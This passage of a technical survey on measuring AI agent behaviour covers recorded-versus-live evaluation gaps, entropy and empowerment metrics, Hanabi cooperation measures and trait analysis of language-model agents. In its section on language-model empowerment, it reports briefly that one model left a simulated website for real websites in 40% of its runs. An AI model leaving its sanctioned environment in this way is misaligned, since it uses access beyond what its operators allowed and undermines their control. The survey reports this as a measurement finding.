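Predicting no shift would give a relative error of 1, so the method was barely useful in ALFWorld. With three components, the error there rose to 1.25, which is worse than predicting no shift. On τ-bench, the error for pairs of components ranged from 0.25 for retrieval with planning to 0.77 for planning with reasoning. The measured shift for planning with reasoning was only about three-quarters as long as predicted, perhaps because the two components have some of the same effects.

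Centring removes another effect of the harness from the distances. On τ-bench, retrieval raised the average log-probability of the recorded actions by a median of 9.6 nats per step, while reasoning lowered it by 6.2. At least 11 of the 12 models moved in the same direction in each case. The experiment compared only predicted and measured coordinates, so it doesn't establish that the effects of harness components on live behaviour are additive.

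### When recorded histories differ from live ones

Whether scores on recordings predict live results depends on what the scores measure. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for self-driving systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The distance between a system's planned path and the recorded one had no significant correlation with its live driving score (−0.36 over seven systems). A score that combined collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the live score over eight systems, but one very cautious system fell from third place on recordings to fifth in live driving, where it lost points for going too slowly.

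For agents that operate computers, *OpenCUA* (2025) reports a clear positive correlation between choosing correct actions on recorded tasks and completing live tasks within 15 steps. A short limit gives an agent little time to recover from mistakes or reach unfamiliar situations. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives two reasons why scores on recorded actions can fail to predict live success. Live agents reach states that differ from the recorded ones, and a recording usually credits one action where several would work. Using log-probabilities reduces the second problem, because an agent that prefers another action can still give the recorded one some probability, but it doesn't address the first.

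*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly live agents leave a recorded path. The agents were two Qwen models that repaired software, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. Gonuguntla took a recorded run, rebuilt its environment at a point 30% or 70% of the way through, and let either the same model or the other one continue. After an early switch to the other model, the first command differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. On average, 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference.

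These figures exaggerate the behavioural gap somewhat, because any change in the text of a command counted as a difference. The smaller model often departed from its own recordings too. After an early restart, only 27% of the remaining steps came before its first difference. The experiment was also small, with 30 tasks per run, and the models solved at most 3% of them.

Gonuguntla tested whether researchers can splice together logs from different models, which assumes that the rest of a recording would still have happened after switching models. Agent Behavior Maps don't assume this, because they return to the recorded history at every step. But if two agents almost never produce the same complete episode, the mismatch λ is close to 1 and the theoretical guarantee doesn't help. The evidence for the maps is then only experimental, and most of the experiments used ALFWorld, where episodes are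 fairly short.

Another problem is that a history can change how an agent acts. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between related tasks and found that the new model tended to adopt the old one's habits. In a shopping task, a 27-billion-parameter model normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than a 4-billion-parameter model. After receiving the smaller model's history, the larger model did both almost as rarely.

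Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found a similar effect in programming. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one and received the weaker model's full history, it recovered only 47% of the difference in their success rates for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a GPT pair. Deleting the history but keeping the weaker model's file edits raised these figures to 64% and 84%.

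If recordings have the same influence during scoring, they could lead different agents to adopt the recording agent's habits, so the agents would look more alike than they are. Two features of Agent Behavior Maps should limit this. The recordings leave out reasoning, and Choi and colleagues found that removing reasoning from a history substantially reduced the transfer of habits. The basic harness also shows only the first observation and the last four steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a shorter history reduced a related effect, in which a model's past errors make new ones more likely.

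Models also become less certain when they read text that they didn't write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read one another's responses to the same prompts. Each model predicted the next word most confidently when reading its own responses. In comparisons across model sizes, this effect was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The study used conversations rather than agents' actions, but log-probabilities computed on another agent's history might likewise make an agent look less decisive than it is when it acts on its own history. Centring would remove a drop in confidence that is the same at every step, but not one that varies between steps.

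Finally, the method works only if researchers can obtain the log-probability that an agent assigns to a given action. Many commercial models don't provide this through their interfaces, which is why all 100 models in the study were open-weight. Human players can't provide it either, so they can't be placed on the map, although their games can serve as reference trajectories.

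## Quantities that mean the same thing in different games

An Agent Behavior Map compares agents on one set of recordings. Another approach measures quantities that exist in every game, such as how varied an agent's actions are, how many situations it reaches, or how much its actions affect what happens next. These quantities describe an agent's relation to its environment without referring to cards, corridors or buttons, so researchers can compute them for both a chess program and a simulated robot.

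### Four quantities

*Action entropy* measures how unpredictable an agent's choices are:

H(A|S) = −Σ p(s) Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where p(s) is the share of its decisions that the agent makes in state s. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. In the start cell of the grid game, A's choice has an entropy of 1 bit, B's has 0.469 bits, and Top's has none.

*Input entropy* measures how widely and evenly an agent spreads its time over the things it observes:

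H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of time the agent spends observing x. Top divides its time equally among nine cells, which gives 3.17 bits, while A uses both routes and has 3.95.

*Information gain* measures how much an agent's experience reveals about the rules of its environment:

I = H(z) − H(z|d).

Here z is the unknown table of what each action does in each state, and d is the recorded data. Top's first episode shows what eight moves do, and repeating it shows nothing new because the grid is deterministic.

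*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions influence the next state:

I(A; S′|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S, S′).

Empowerment here means how much information the next state gives about the agent's action. An agent in the top-left corner that tosses a coin to decide which wall to walk into has an action entropy of 1 bit but zero empowerment, because it stays where it is either way.

Authors use "empowerment" for two quantities. The formula above gives *realised* empowerment, which depends on the agent's own choices. *Potential* empowerment is the largest value that any set of action probabilities could achieve in a state. In the start cell it is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the four moves have three different results. A state's potential empowerment is the same for every agent, so agents differ in potential empowerment only through the states they visit.

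None of the four quantities distinguishes Top from Left. They measure how much an agent varies, explores or controls, so two agents with identical values may behave very differently. A large gap in one of these quantities is evidence that two agents behave differently, but a small gap is only weak evidence that they behave alike.

### Seven agents in four games

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, computed input entropy, information gain and realised empowerment for recorded play in three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and a tree-chopping task in Minecraft. One of their seven agents did nothing, one acted at random, and one used PPO to maximise its score. The other four used two curiosity methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching screens that a neural network predicts badly. Each method had one version with the game's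 reward added and one without. The researchers recorded 100 million frames per agent in each Atari game. In Minecraft they recorded 12 million and left out ICM.

They shrank every screen to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels, then counted how often each image and action led to each next image. Input entropy and empowerment follow directly from these counts. For information gain, they started from a belief that gave every possible next image equal weight and updated it once for each distinct transition. They also measured each agent's similarity to human players as the overlap (Jaccard index) between the set of images the agent had seen and the set the human players had seen.

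The table gives the correlations over all 26 pairs of agent and game.

| Quantity | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Matusch and colleagues concluded that input entropy and information gain reflect human-like play better than reward does. However, much of the agreement comes from the agent that did nothing, which ranked lowest on nearly every measure in every game. Recalculating from the published values without that agent lowers the correlation between input entropy and human similarity from 0.96 to 0.80 in Breakout, from 0.89 to 0.62 in Seaquest, and from 0.83 to 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, input entropy separated the inactive agent from the six active ones but did not indicate which active agent played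 most like a person.

The results for information gain also depend on the estimator. The correlation with human similarity was 0.79 when the researchers counted each transition once, and −0.36 when they updated the belief at every repetition. They preferred the first method because the games are nearly deterministic, so seeing a transition once is enough to learn it. That is reasonable, but two papers can both report quite different quantities as "information gain".

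Input entropy and information gain correlated at 0.95, so measuring both adds little. Empowerment was more distinct, correlating with them at 0.66 and 0.55.

Some findings about input entropy held across games. The two curiosity agents that ignored reward had two of the three highest input entropies in each of the three Atari games. Empowerment was much less consistent. RND with reward had the lowest empowerment of the six active agents in Breakout and the highest of any agent in Minecraft. These are comparisons of training methods, since the researchers trained the learning agents separately in each game.

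### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The agents in that study are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the quantities. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) measured them for adults, children and learned agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. They defined a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and by any improvement in the player's condition, instead of using a shrunken image of the screen. A tree in a slightly different position therefore didn't count as a new state.

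People with higher entropy and empowerment tended to unlock more of the game's achievements, but information gain was not consistently related to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that players can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Their empowerment figure is the sum of the potential empowerment of every state, based on the transitions each player has experienced. It therefore tends to grow as someone plays longer and sees more, so it partly measures how much experience they have.

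*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) extends realised empowerment to agents that read and write text. Counting transitions works badly for text because two sentences can describe the same state in different words. The paper's method, EELMA, converts text to vectors and trains a neural network to pick out the true later observation from a set of decoys. It does this once from the current observation alone and once with the agent's action added. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action influenced the future.

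The researchers checked EELMA on a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. When the researchers paraphrased the grid's descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 bits for counting.

They then tested four language models, all now superseded, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Models with higher empowerment earned more reward in three of the four domains. Across all 16 pairs of model and domain, however, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was only 0.39, too low to rule out chance with so few points. The entropy of visited states (0.16) and of actions (0.09) correlated with reward even more weakly.

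The overall correlation is weak partly because the values aren't comparable between domains. GPT-4o's empowerment was 0.71 bits on the Reddit site and 0.46 bits on a shop's administration pages, yet it earned more reward on the administration pages.

High empowerment also had causes unrelated to skill. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the simulated Reddit for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment while it failed its tasks. In a set of retail customer-service tasks where every model nearly always failed, smaller models had higher empowerment because they made invalid requests that produced varied error messages. A behavioural metric should register these differences in behaviour, but they make empowerment misleading as a measure of ability.

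EELMA can also score individual actions. In a task where the agent had to find a username and password, typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, and typing invalid ones had −0.094 bits. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second estimate is off by at least 0.094 bits.

### How a program reaches its decision

Ivan Bravi and colleagues looked at the decision process itself. In *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing*, they recorded five things at every step of a game:

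- the action the program chose
- how often it considered each action
- the value it gave each action
- the share of its computing budget it used
- its *convergence*, the share of the budget after which its choice stopped changing.

Any program that plans by simulating moves can supply most of these quantities in any game. To compare two programs in identical situations, the researchers let one play while a second, the "shadow agent", received the same states and chose actions that had no effect on the game.

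One study tested 15 versions of Monte Carlo tree search, each with a different formula for guiding the search, and three simpler programs in five small arcade games. In Aliens, which resembles Space Invaders, one tree-search version used its whole budget and won 44% of its games, while one-step look-ahead won 69% with less than 0.6% of the budget. In Racebet, where the player bets on a camel race, one version kept switching its preferred move at almost every step until its budget for that step ran out. Near the end of the race, when the winner became obvious, it began to settle on a move quickly.

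The comparisons also helped to explain failures. In Brainman, the player must push a key, the game's only movable object, into a door. Four of the versions whose formula favoured staying away from movable objects agreed on about half their moves, and their shared avoidance of the key made winning impossible.

The frequencies don't mean the same thing for every program. One-step look-ahead considers each action once, so its frequencies are all equal, like the random agent's. The KL divergence between the two is therefore zero, although one always picks the move that looks best and the other picks at random. Comparing the chosen actions avoids this problem.

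### Hints and risks in Hanabi

Some measures are narrower than entropy but broader than a single move. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and work together to play cards in order. A player can spend a shared token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, described agents by two numbers between 0 and 1:

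- *Communicativeness* is the share of turns on which the agent gives a hint, out of those on which a token is available. An agent that hints on 12 of 20 such turns scores 0.6.
- *Information per play* is the average number of facts (colour and number) that the agent knows about each card it plays, divided by two. An agent that plays ten cards, knowing both facts about four of them, one fact about another four and nothing about the last two, also scores 0.6.

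Communicativeness distinguishes an agent that hints unpredictably from one that discards unpredictably, which action entropy would not. It measures a general tendency to hint, since it does not depend on which hint the agent gives. Dividing by the number of opportunities to hint keeps long games, or games with many spare tokens, from inflating the score.

An earlier paper, *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019), used risk aversion instead of information per play. Risk aversion is the average probability, from the agent's point of view, that the cards it plays will fit. A partner can't calculate this during the game because it depends on cards the partner can't see.

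To find out how much the two numbers leave out, Canaan and colleagues divided each into 20 bands and searched for the best rule-based agent in each of the 400 combinations. They repeated the search three times. Agents from different searches but the same combination chose the same action in 62% of recorded states. That is far above chance, with 13 legal actions on average, but agents with nearly the same values on both measures still differed on more than a third of their decisions.

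An agent's scores also depend on its partner, because it cannot play well-informed cards without receiving hints. Canaan and colleagues built an agent that estimated its partner's two scores during play and chose a strategy to match. It averaged 10.37 points, compared with 12.25 for a single fixed strategy and 12.99 for an agent given the partner's scores in advance. The researchers attribute the adapting agent's lower result to its own play, which changed the behaviour it was trying to measure.

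The same group then studied neural networks trained with rule-based partners. *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that most networks played well only with partners they had met in training, though training with one particular partner led to a much more general policy. The project's code, *hanabi ad hoc learning*, records communicativeness and information per play, so the measures carried over from rule-based agents to learned ones. To use them in another game, someone would have to decide what counts as a hint and when an agent can give one.

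### A common vocabulary for different games

In 2014, Gomes and colleagues tried to automate that kind of decision for robots. Someone first lists the groups of things in the task, such as robots, a gate and walls, along with their changing attributes and a way to measure the distance between them. Software then calculates the same kinds of feature for any task:

- the size of each group, if it can change
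- the average attributes of its members
- how far apart its members are
- the distance between each pair of groups.

The description consists of each feature's average and final value, plus the length of the run, so ten features produce 21 numbers. The software standardises each number by subtracting the mean for the current population of robot controllers and dividing by the standard deviation.

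In the grid game, the number of moves left to the goal is the same for Top and Left at every step. The average column, counting from 0, is 2.89 for Top and 1.11 for Left. Distance to the goal makes sense in far more games than column number does, but here only column number distinguishes the two agents.

Gomes and colleagues also tried giving more weight to features that were informative about success. This significantly improved the evolved robots in only one of three tasks. The weighting favours differences in skill over differences in style, as does choosing JSON tokens that predict the winner.

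*BehAVE* (Rašajski, Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) compares behaviour across games using video. Standard video encoders tend to group clips by game, even when players are doing the same thing, because each game looks different. The researchers recorded video and key presses from 25 first-person shooters. They used hand-written rules to turn the key presses in each one-second clip into a caption, and a language model to turn the caption into a vector. They then trained a small network to move each clip's encoding towards its caption's vector, so that clips of aiming a gun in different games ended up close together.

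After training on a single shooter, the system could recognise types of action in shooters it had not been trained on. Training on Minecraft, a game from another genre, improved accuracy on shooters by up to 22%. Researchers could use labels like these to compare how much time players spend aiming or moving in different games. But Rašajski and colleagues relied on games with much the same controls, and captions for key presses in a shooter would not describe moves in chess.

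### When equal numbers mean equal behaviour

The random agent in the study by Matusch and colleagues is a useful test of whether numbers from different games are comparable, because it followed the same policy in every game, choosing each action with equal probability. The table gives its empowerment before and after dividing by the largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of actions. The last column gives the PPO agent's empowerment divided by the random agent's.

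| Game | Actions | Random agent, nats | Random agent, share of maximum | PPO relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 4 | 0.404 | 0.291 | 0.86 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 0.611 | 0.211 | 1.42 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 18 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 1.08 |
| Minecraft | 10 | 0.077 | 0.033 | 1.40 |

Adjusting for the number of actions doesn't bring the values closer together. The highest is about eight times the lowest before the adjustment and nine times afterwards. The remaining differences come from the games and from how the researchers encoded the screens. In Breakout, for example, almost every action moves the paddle and so changes the screen.

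Adjusting action entropy for the number of available actions can make a comparison between games worse. Suppose two games each offer a choice between going left and going right, but the first has one button for each direction and the second has nine. An agent that goes left and right equally often, and always uses the same button for each direction, has an action entropy of 1 bit in both games. Dividing by the maximum possible entropy gives 1.00 in the first game and 0.24 in the second, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

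Potential empowerment is a better maximum because it counts only actions with different effects, and it is 1 bit in both of these games. When Song and colleagues made puzzles more complex by adding boxes to a grid and disks to the Tower of Hanoi, the agents' empowerment fell relative to this maximum, and so did their rewards. However, calculating the maximum requires a reliable model of what every action does, which is practical only in small games.

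Dividing by the random agent's value, as in the last column, removes any effect of the game that multiplies every agent's score equally, but it doesn't account for how much better than random an agent could do. A ratio of 0.86 in Breakout may depend more on how easily random play moves the paddle than on PPO.

Agreement rates need a correction for chance. Two random agents agree a third of the time in Aliens, which has three actions, and a quarter of the time in the other four games that Bravi and colleagues used. Subtracting the chance rate from the agreement rate, then dividing by one minus the chance rate, turns 50% agreement into 0.25 in Aliens and 0.33 in the others.

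Episode length is harder to correct for. Agent A makes one random choice per episode. Its action entropy averages 0.125 bits per move on the five-by-five grid but only 0.056 on a ten-by-ten grid, where the trip takes 18 moves. The total per episode is 1 bit on both. For an agent that tosses a coin at every move, the average stays the same and the total grows with episode length. Researchers therefore need to know whether a habit occurs once per episode or at every move to choose between an average and a total.

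The amount of recorded data also affects these measures. Input entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of frames, which is 16.30 nats for 12 million frames. The random agent's value in Minecraft was 16.23, so nearly every frame was a new image, and a longer recording would almost certainly have raised the figure. Estimates of empowerment can be too high when situations rarely recur. If an image appears twice, followed by a different action and a different next image each time, the agent appears to have complete control even if its actions had no effect. Equally long recordings and coarser states reduce both problems.

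A last option is to standardise each quantity within each game, as Gomes and colleagues did within each task. A value of 1 then means an agent is one standard deviation above the average of the agents tested in that game. Researchers can then check whether an agent that stands out in one game also stands out in another, provided the same agents play both. But an agent's value changes whenever someone adds another agent, and equal values in two games don't mean the agent did the same thing in both.

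## Finding traits that persist across tasks

A finding transfers only if the difference between agents persists across environments, though the behaviour itself can change. Suppose one agent spends 10% of its steps on testing in a simple task and 40% in a complicated one, while another spends 20% and 50%. Both agents test much more in the complicated task, but the second tests 10 percentage points more than the first in each. Psychologists call a tendency a *trait* if it recurs across situations and distinguishes one individual from another.

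In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for traits in language-model agents. Their method, A-B-D (for "Agent Behavioral-Data"), uses logs that other researchers had published. They collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, then removed trajectories that were too short or incomplete and models that appeared in only one type of task. They sampled at most 30 trajectories from each remaining combination of model, task type and harness, which left 27,803 trajectories by 80 models in 50 harnesses. These covered 12 task types, such as software engineering, web browsing, office work and dialogue.

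### From steps to features

The agents had different tools, so their raw actions weren't comparable. Zhao and colleagues labelled every step with Act-ONOMY, a vocabulary that Gao, Sun and colleagues built from 565 descriptions of agents in research papers (*How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, 2026). It sorts 46 actions into ten groups, including planning, reasoning, executing and evaluating. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each of the 947,383 steps along with the eight before it, picked out up to three short quotations per step, and labelled each quotation.

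The labels turn a trajectory into a sequence, and the researchers computed 211 features of four kinds from it. The table illustrates the four kinds with a made-up run of six steps: planning; executing; evaluating and planning; executing; evaluating; executing.

| Kind of feature | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 12 | Planning accounts for 2 of the 7 labels, or 0.29 |
| Co-occurrence | 46 | Planning and evaluating share one step in six, 1.5 times the rate expected by chance |
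| Transition | 103 | A step with planning always leads to a step with executing, so the probability is 1 |
| Stage | 50 | Planning has an average position of 0.2, where 0 is the first step and 1 the last |

Another 107 features, bringing the total to 318, describe the agents' wording. They come from LIWC-22, a program that measures how often a text uses words from categories such as pronouns, negations and positive emotion.

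### Removing the effects of task and harness

A harness that demands a written plan at every step will make any model look like a planner. To remove such effects, Zhao and colleagues fitted an equation to each feature:

value = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder.

The researchers then subtracted the task and harness effects. If terminal tasks raise the share of planning by 0.04 and a harness raises it by 0.10, a run with a share of 0.30 drops to 0.16, before they add a constant that is the same for every run. The equation must include the model effect, even though they don't subtract it, because otherwise a harness run mostly with one verbose model would appear to cause the verbosity. They also dropped any harness that had run only one model, because its effect couldn't be separated from the model's.

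The equation assumes that a harness shifts every model by the same amount. Research on success rates suggests that this is often wrong. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of agent rankings as the share of variance that comes from real differences between the things being ranked. On nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (a model with its harness) had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the underlying models had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841, largely because different models did well in different harnesses. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the figures for models by at most 0.097.

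If behaviour works the same way, any effect a harness has on one model in particular stays in that model's average after the A-B-D adjustment. Such effects are hard to detect because 12 of the 21 sources had only one harness.

### Three filters

The first filter tests whether a feature is stable within a task type. For each combination of model and task type, Zhao and colleagues randomly divided the runs into halves and averaged the feature in each half. They then correlated the two sets of averages across all combinations. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation, r, understates the reliability of an average over all the runs. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability of the full average:

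reliability = 2r/(1 + r).

If r = 0.6, the corrected value is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. This is because r is the share of variance in the half averages that comes from real differences, so noise contributes the other 0.4. Doubling the data halves the noise variance to 0.2, and 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The researchers kept the 179 of 318 features that had a corrected value of at least 0.7.

The second filter directly tested whether features transfer between task types. For each feature, and for every pair of task types with at least four models in common, the researchers correlated the models' averages on one type with their averages on the other. They kept the 118 features whose correlation, averaged over all pairs, was at least 0.3.

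The last filter is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the remaining variance that is due to the model:

ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs of the same model).

Seventy-nine features had an ICC of at least 0.10. Of these, 48 concerned wording and 31 concerned behaviour, as recorded in the step labels. This was 45% of all the wording features and 15% of all the behaviour features.

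The second and third thresholds are lenient. With a correlation of 0.3 and normally distributed values, two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order on both tasks only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.3 because correlations in research on human personality rarely exceed it. Features that meet this threshold are therefore about as consistent as human traits, but not necessarily good at predicting what an agent will do in a new task. Most of the features that passed exceeded the minimum, however. The median for the 31 features from step labels was 0.51, which corresponds to the same order 67% of the time.

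The correlations can also be very noisy. If two task types have only four models in common and the feature's values on one are unrelated to its values on the other, a correlation above 0.3 occurs by chance 35% of the time. Averaging over as many as 66 pairs of task types reduces the noise, but less than averaging over 66 independent pairs would, because the same models appear in many of the pairs.

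With an ICC of 0.10, 90% of the remaining variance lies between runs of the same model, so it is hard to tell from one run which model produced it. An average over 30 comparable runs would be much more informative, with a reliability of 0.77 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The traits therefore describe how models tend to behave over many runs, and a single run may look quite different.

### Six factors

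Many of the 79 features rise and fall together. Zhao and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain these correlations. They found two factors in the step labels and four in the wording.

| Factor | Meaning of a high score | High-scoring models | Low-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
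| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Often writes "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking in positive terms | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
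| Absolutist | Often writes "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most other models are near the average |

Some of the trait names are misleading. "Talkative" measures sentence form rather than length, and a "responsible" agent addresses its reader politely, whether or not it acts responsibly.

The planful and deliberate factors account for 78% of the variance in the 31 features, but much of that follows from how the features are defined. Twenty of them concern planning or reasoning, and a model that plans at nearly every step will automatically score high for planning early, planning late, and moving from almost anything to planning.

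The analysis also had only eighty models, fewer than two for each of the 48 wording features, when a common rule of thumb is at least five. Many of the models are successive versions from one developer, so they aren't independent. Small samples of models also make estimates of variance shares imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of safety scores for five models in four harnesses at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

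To check whether the factors depended on one kind of task, Zhao and colleagues removed each of the 12 task types in turn and repeated the analysis. They compared the old and new factors with a coefficient that equals 1 when the patterns of features match perfectly. Both factors from the step labels reappeared every time, with coefficients of at least 0.97. The absolutist factor was the least stable. Its coefficient fell to 0.61 without the software engineering tasks, and it had no match without the dialogue tasks.

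This is a weaker test of transfer than it may seem, because any two of these analyses share most of their data and so should largely agree. The check also compares how the features group together, which could stay the same even if the models ranked differently on them. A stronger test would use models' scores on 11 task types to predict their behaviour on the twelfth.

The published scores list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a version date and once without. The two entries are probably the same model, so their scores should match. They differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors, less than the 1.1 expected for two unrelated models. On the absolutist factor they differ by 3.0, which is further evidence that this factor isn't a stable trait.

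### How good the labels are

Zhao and colleagues compared the language model's labels with one person's on 56 steps. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The planful and deliberate factors depend heavily on those last two labels. The language model found planning in 22 steps, and the person found it in 11.

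People can apply the labels more consistently, at least to tidier text. Two of Act-ONOMY's developers reached a kappa of 0.87 for its main groups when labelling 20 sentences from research papers. *Failure as a Process*, a study of coding agents by a different team (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), had two people review every failed run and reported kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for its main labels. Both reviewers started from the same draft by a language model, which probably raised their agreement.

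The filters can't detect a mistake that an annotator makes everywhere. If the annotator labels every sentence that starts with "Let me" as planning, the resulting feature will measure use of that phrase rather than planning, but it may still be stable, consistent across tasks and different for each model.

Differences in what the logs contain could have a similar effect. Most OpenAI models score below average on the planful factor, and OpenAI usually doesn't release its models' raw reasoning, so the annotator may have seen less of their planning. This probably isn't the full explanation, because OpenAI's two open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible, also score low.

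### What models report about themselves

Giving models a personality questionnaire is a much easier way to measure traits. Zhao and colleagues compared their factors with models' answers about the "Big Five" dimensions of human personality, such as extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The correlations averaged 0.11 in absolute value, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. The energetic factor's correlation with extraversion was 0.07. Among the pairs that should have matched, the largest correlation was 0.20, between the responsible factor and agreeableness, but it was in the wrong direction.

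In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30. The reported significance level for the energetic factor implies a sample of about 65 models, so the 95% confidence interval for that factor's correlation runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.31, which just includes the human figure. The concepts also match only loosely, since saying "Great, I can see" while reading a file isn't the same as being extraverted. Still, the results give no reason to use a questionnaire instead of recorded behaviour.

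### Longer runs and harder tasks

Planfulness was the only factor with a significant positive correlation with success, at 0.38. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps agents succeed. But newer models are also more planful, and they may succeed more often for other reasons. How new a model is may therefore be a *confounder*, a third variable that affects both planfulness and success.

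Task difficulty is a particularly common confounder. Several studies have reported that coding agents take more steps when they fail, but difficulty alone can produce this pattern. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one. It attempts equal numbers of each and solves 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. Its failed runs then average 55 steps and its successful runs 30, even though length is unrelated to success within either kind of task.

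*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares the lengths of failed and successful runs, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 software tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. The pattern reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. Across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

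Comparing agents on the same task is confounded by ability, because the agents that solve a task tend to be stronger and may take more steps whatever the outcome. Controlling for both agent and task would require repeated attempts by one agent at one task, but each agent in this data made only one attempt per task. The reversal therefore shows that length by itself isn't a reliable sign of failure, but not that taking more steps helps.

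Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68. How long an agent waited hardly varied with the size of the required fix. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both small and large fixes, while Claude 4 Sonnet, in the OpenHands harness, waited until about step 9.5. That looks like a trait, but fix size is a poor guide to difficulty, since all 19 agents failed on 12 tasks that needed changes to ten lines or fewer.

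### Consistency within one agent

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) measures how similar an agent's runs are to one another. It uses 12 features, such as the number of steps, the share of steps with errors, and the share spent on editing, to describe 9,191 runs by six coding agents. A classifier predicts success from these features, and *SHAP values* divide each prediction among them. For example, a run might get +0.4 for being short and −0.1 for its errors. An agent's consistency is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of its runs, with a maximum of 1.

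| Agent | All runs | Repeated runs of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The sixth agent, GPT-4o, scored 0.814 over all its runs, but only four tasks had enough repeated runs to calculate the other figure. It solved about as many tasks as Llama 405B (25% and 26%), so consistency and success are different quantities. Banerjee and Raichura mainly conclude that the Llama agents act fairly consistently when they repeat a task but have no stable approach across tasks.

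The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. When the researchers compared the standardised features directly instead of the SHAP values, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT agents no longer stood out. The classifier behind the SHAP values was only moderately accurate (0.69, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1). All three Llama agents ran in the same harness, so the harness may account for some of the gap. Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less consistent when repeating one task than over all its runs, perhaps because the tasks with at least three attempts were unusual.

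This consistency isn't the same as having a trait. If every agent followed the same routine on every task, they would all score 1 and be indistinguishable. Conversely, the two agents that raised their share of testing from 10% to 40% and from 20% to 50% might look inconsistent on this measure, but in A-B-D the difference between them would be perfectly stable.

### Fingerprints of coding agents

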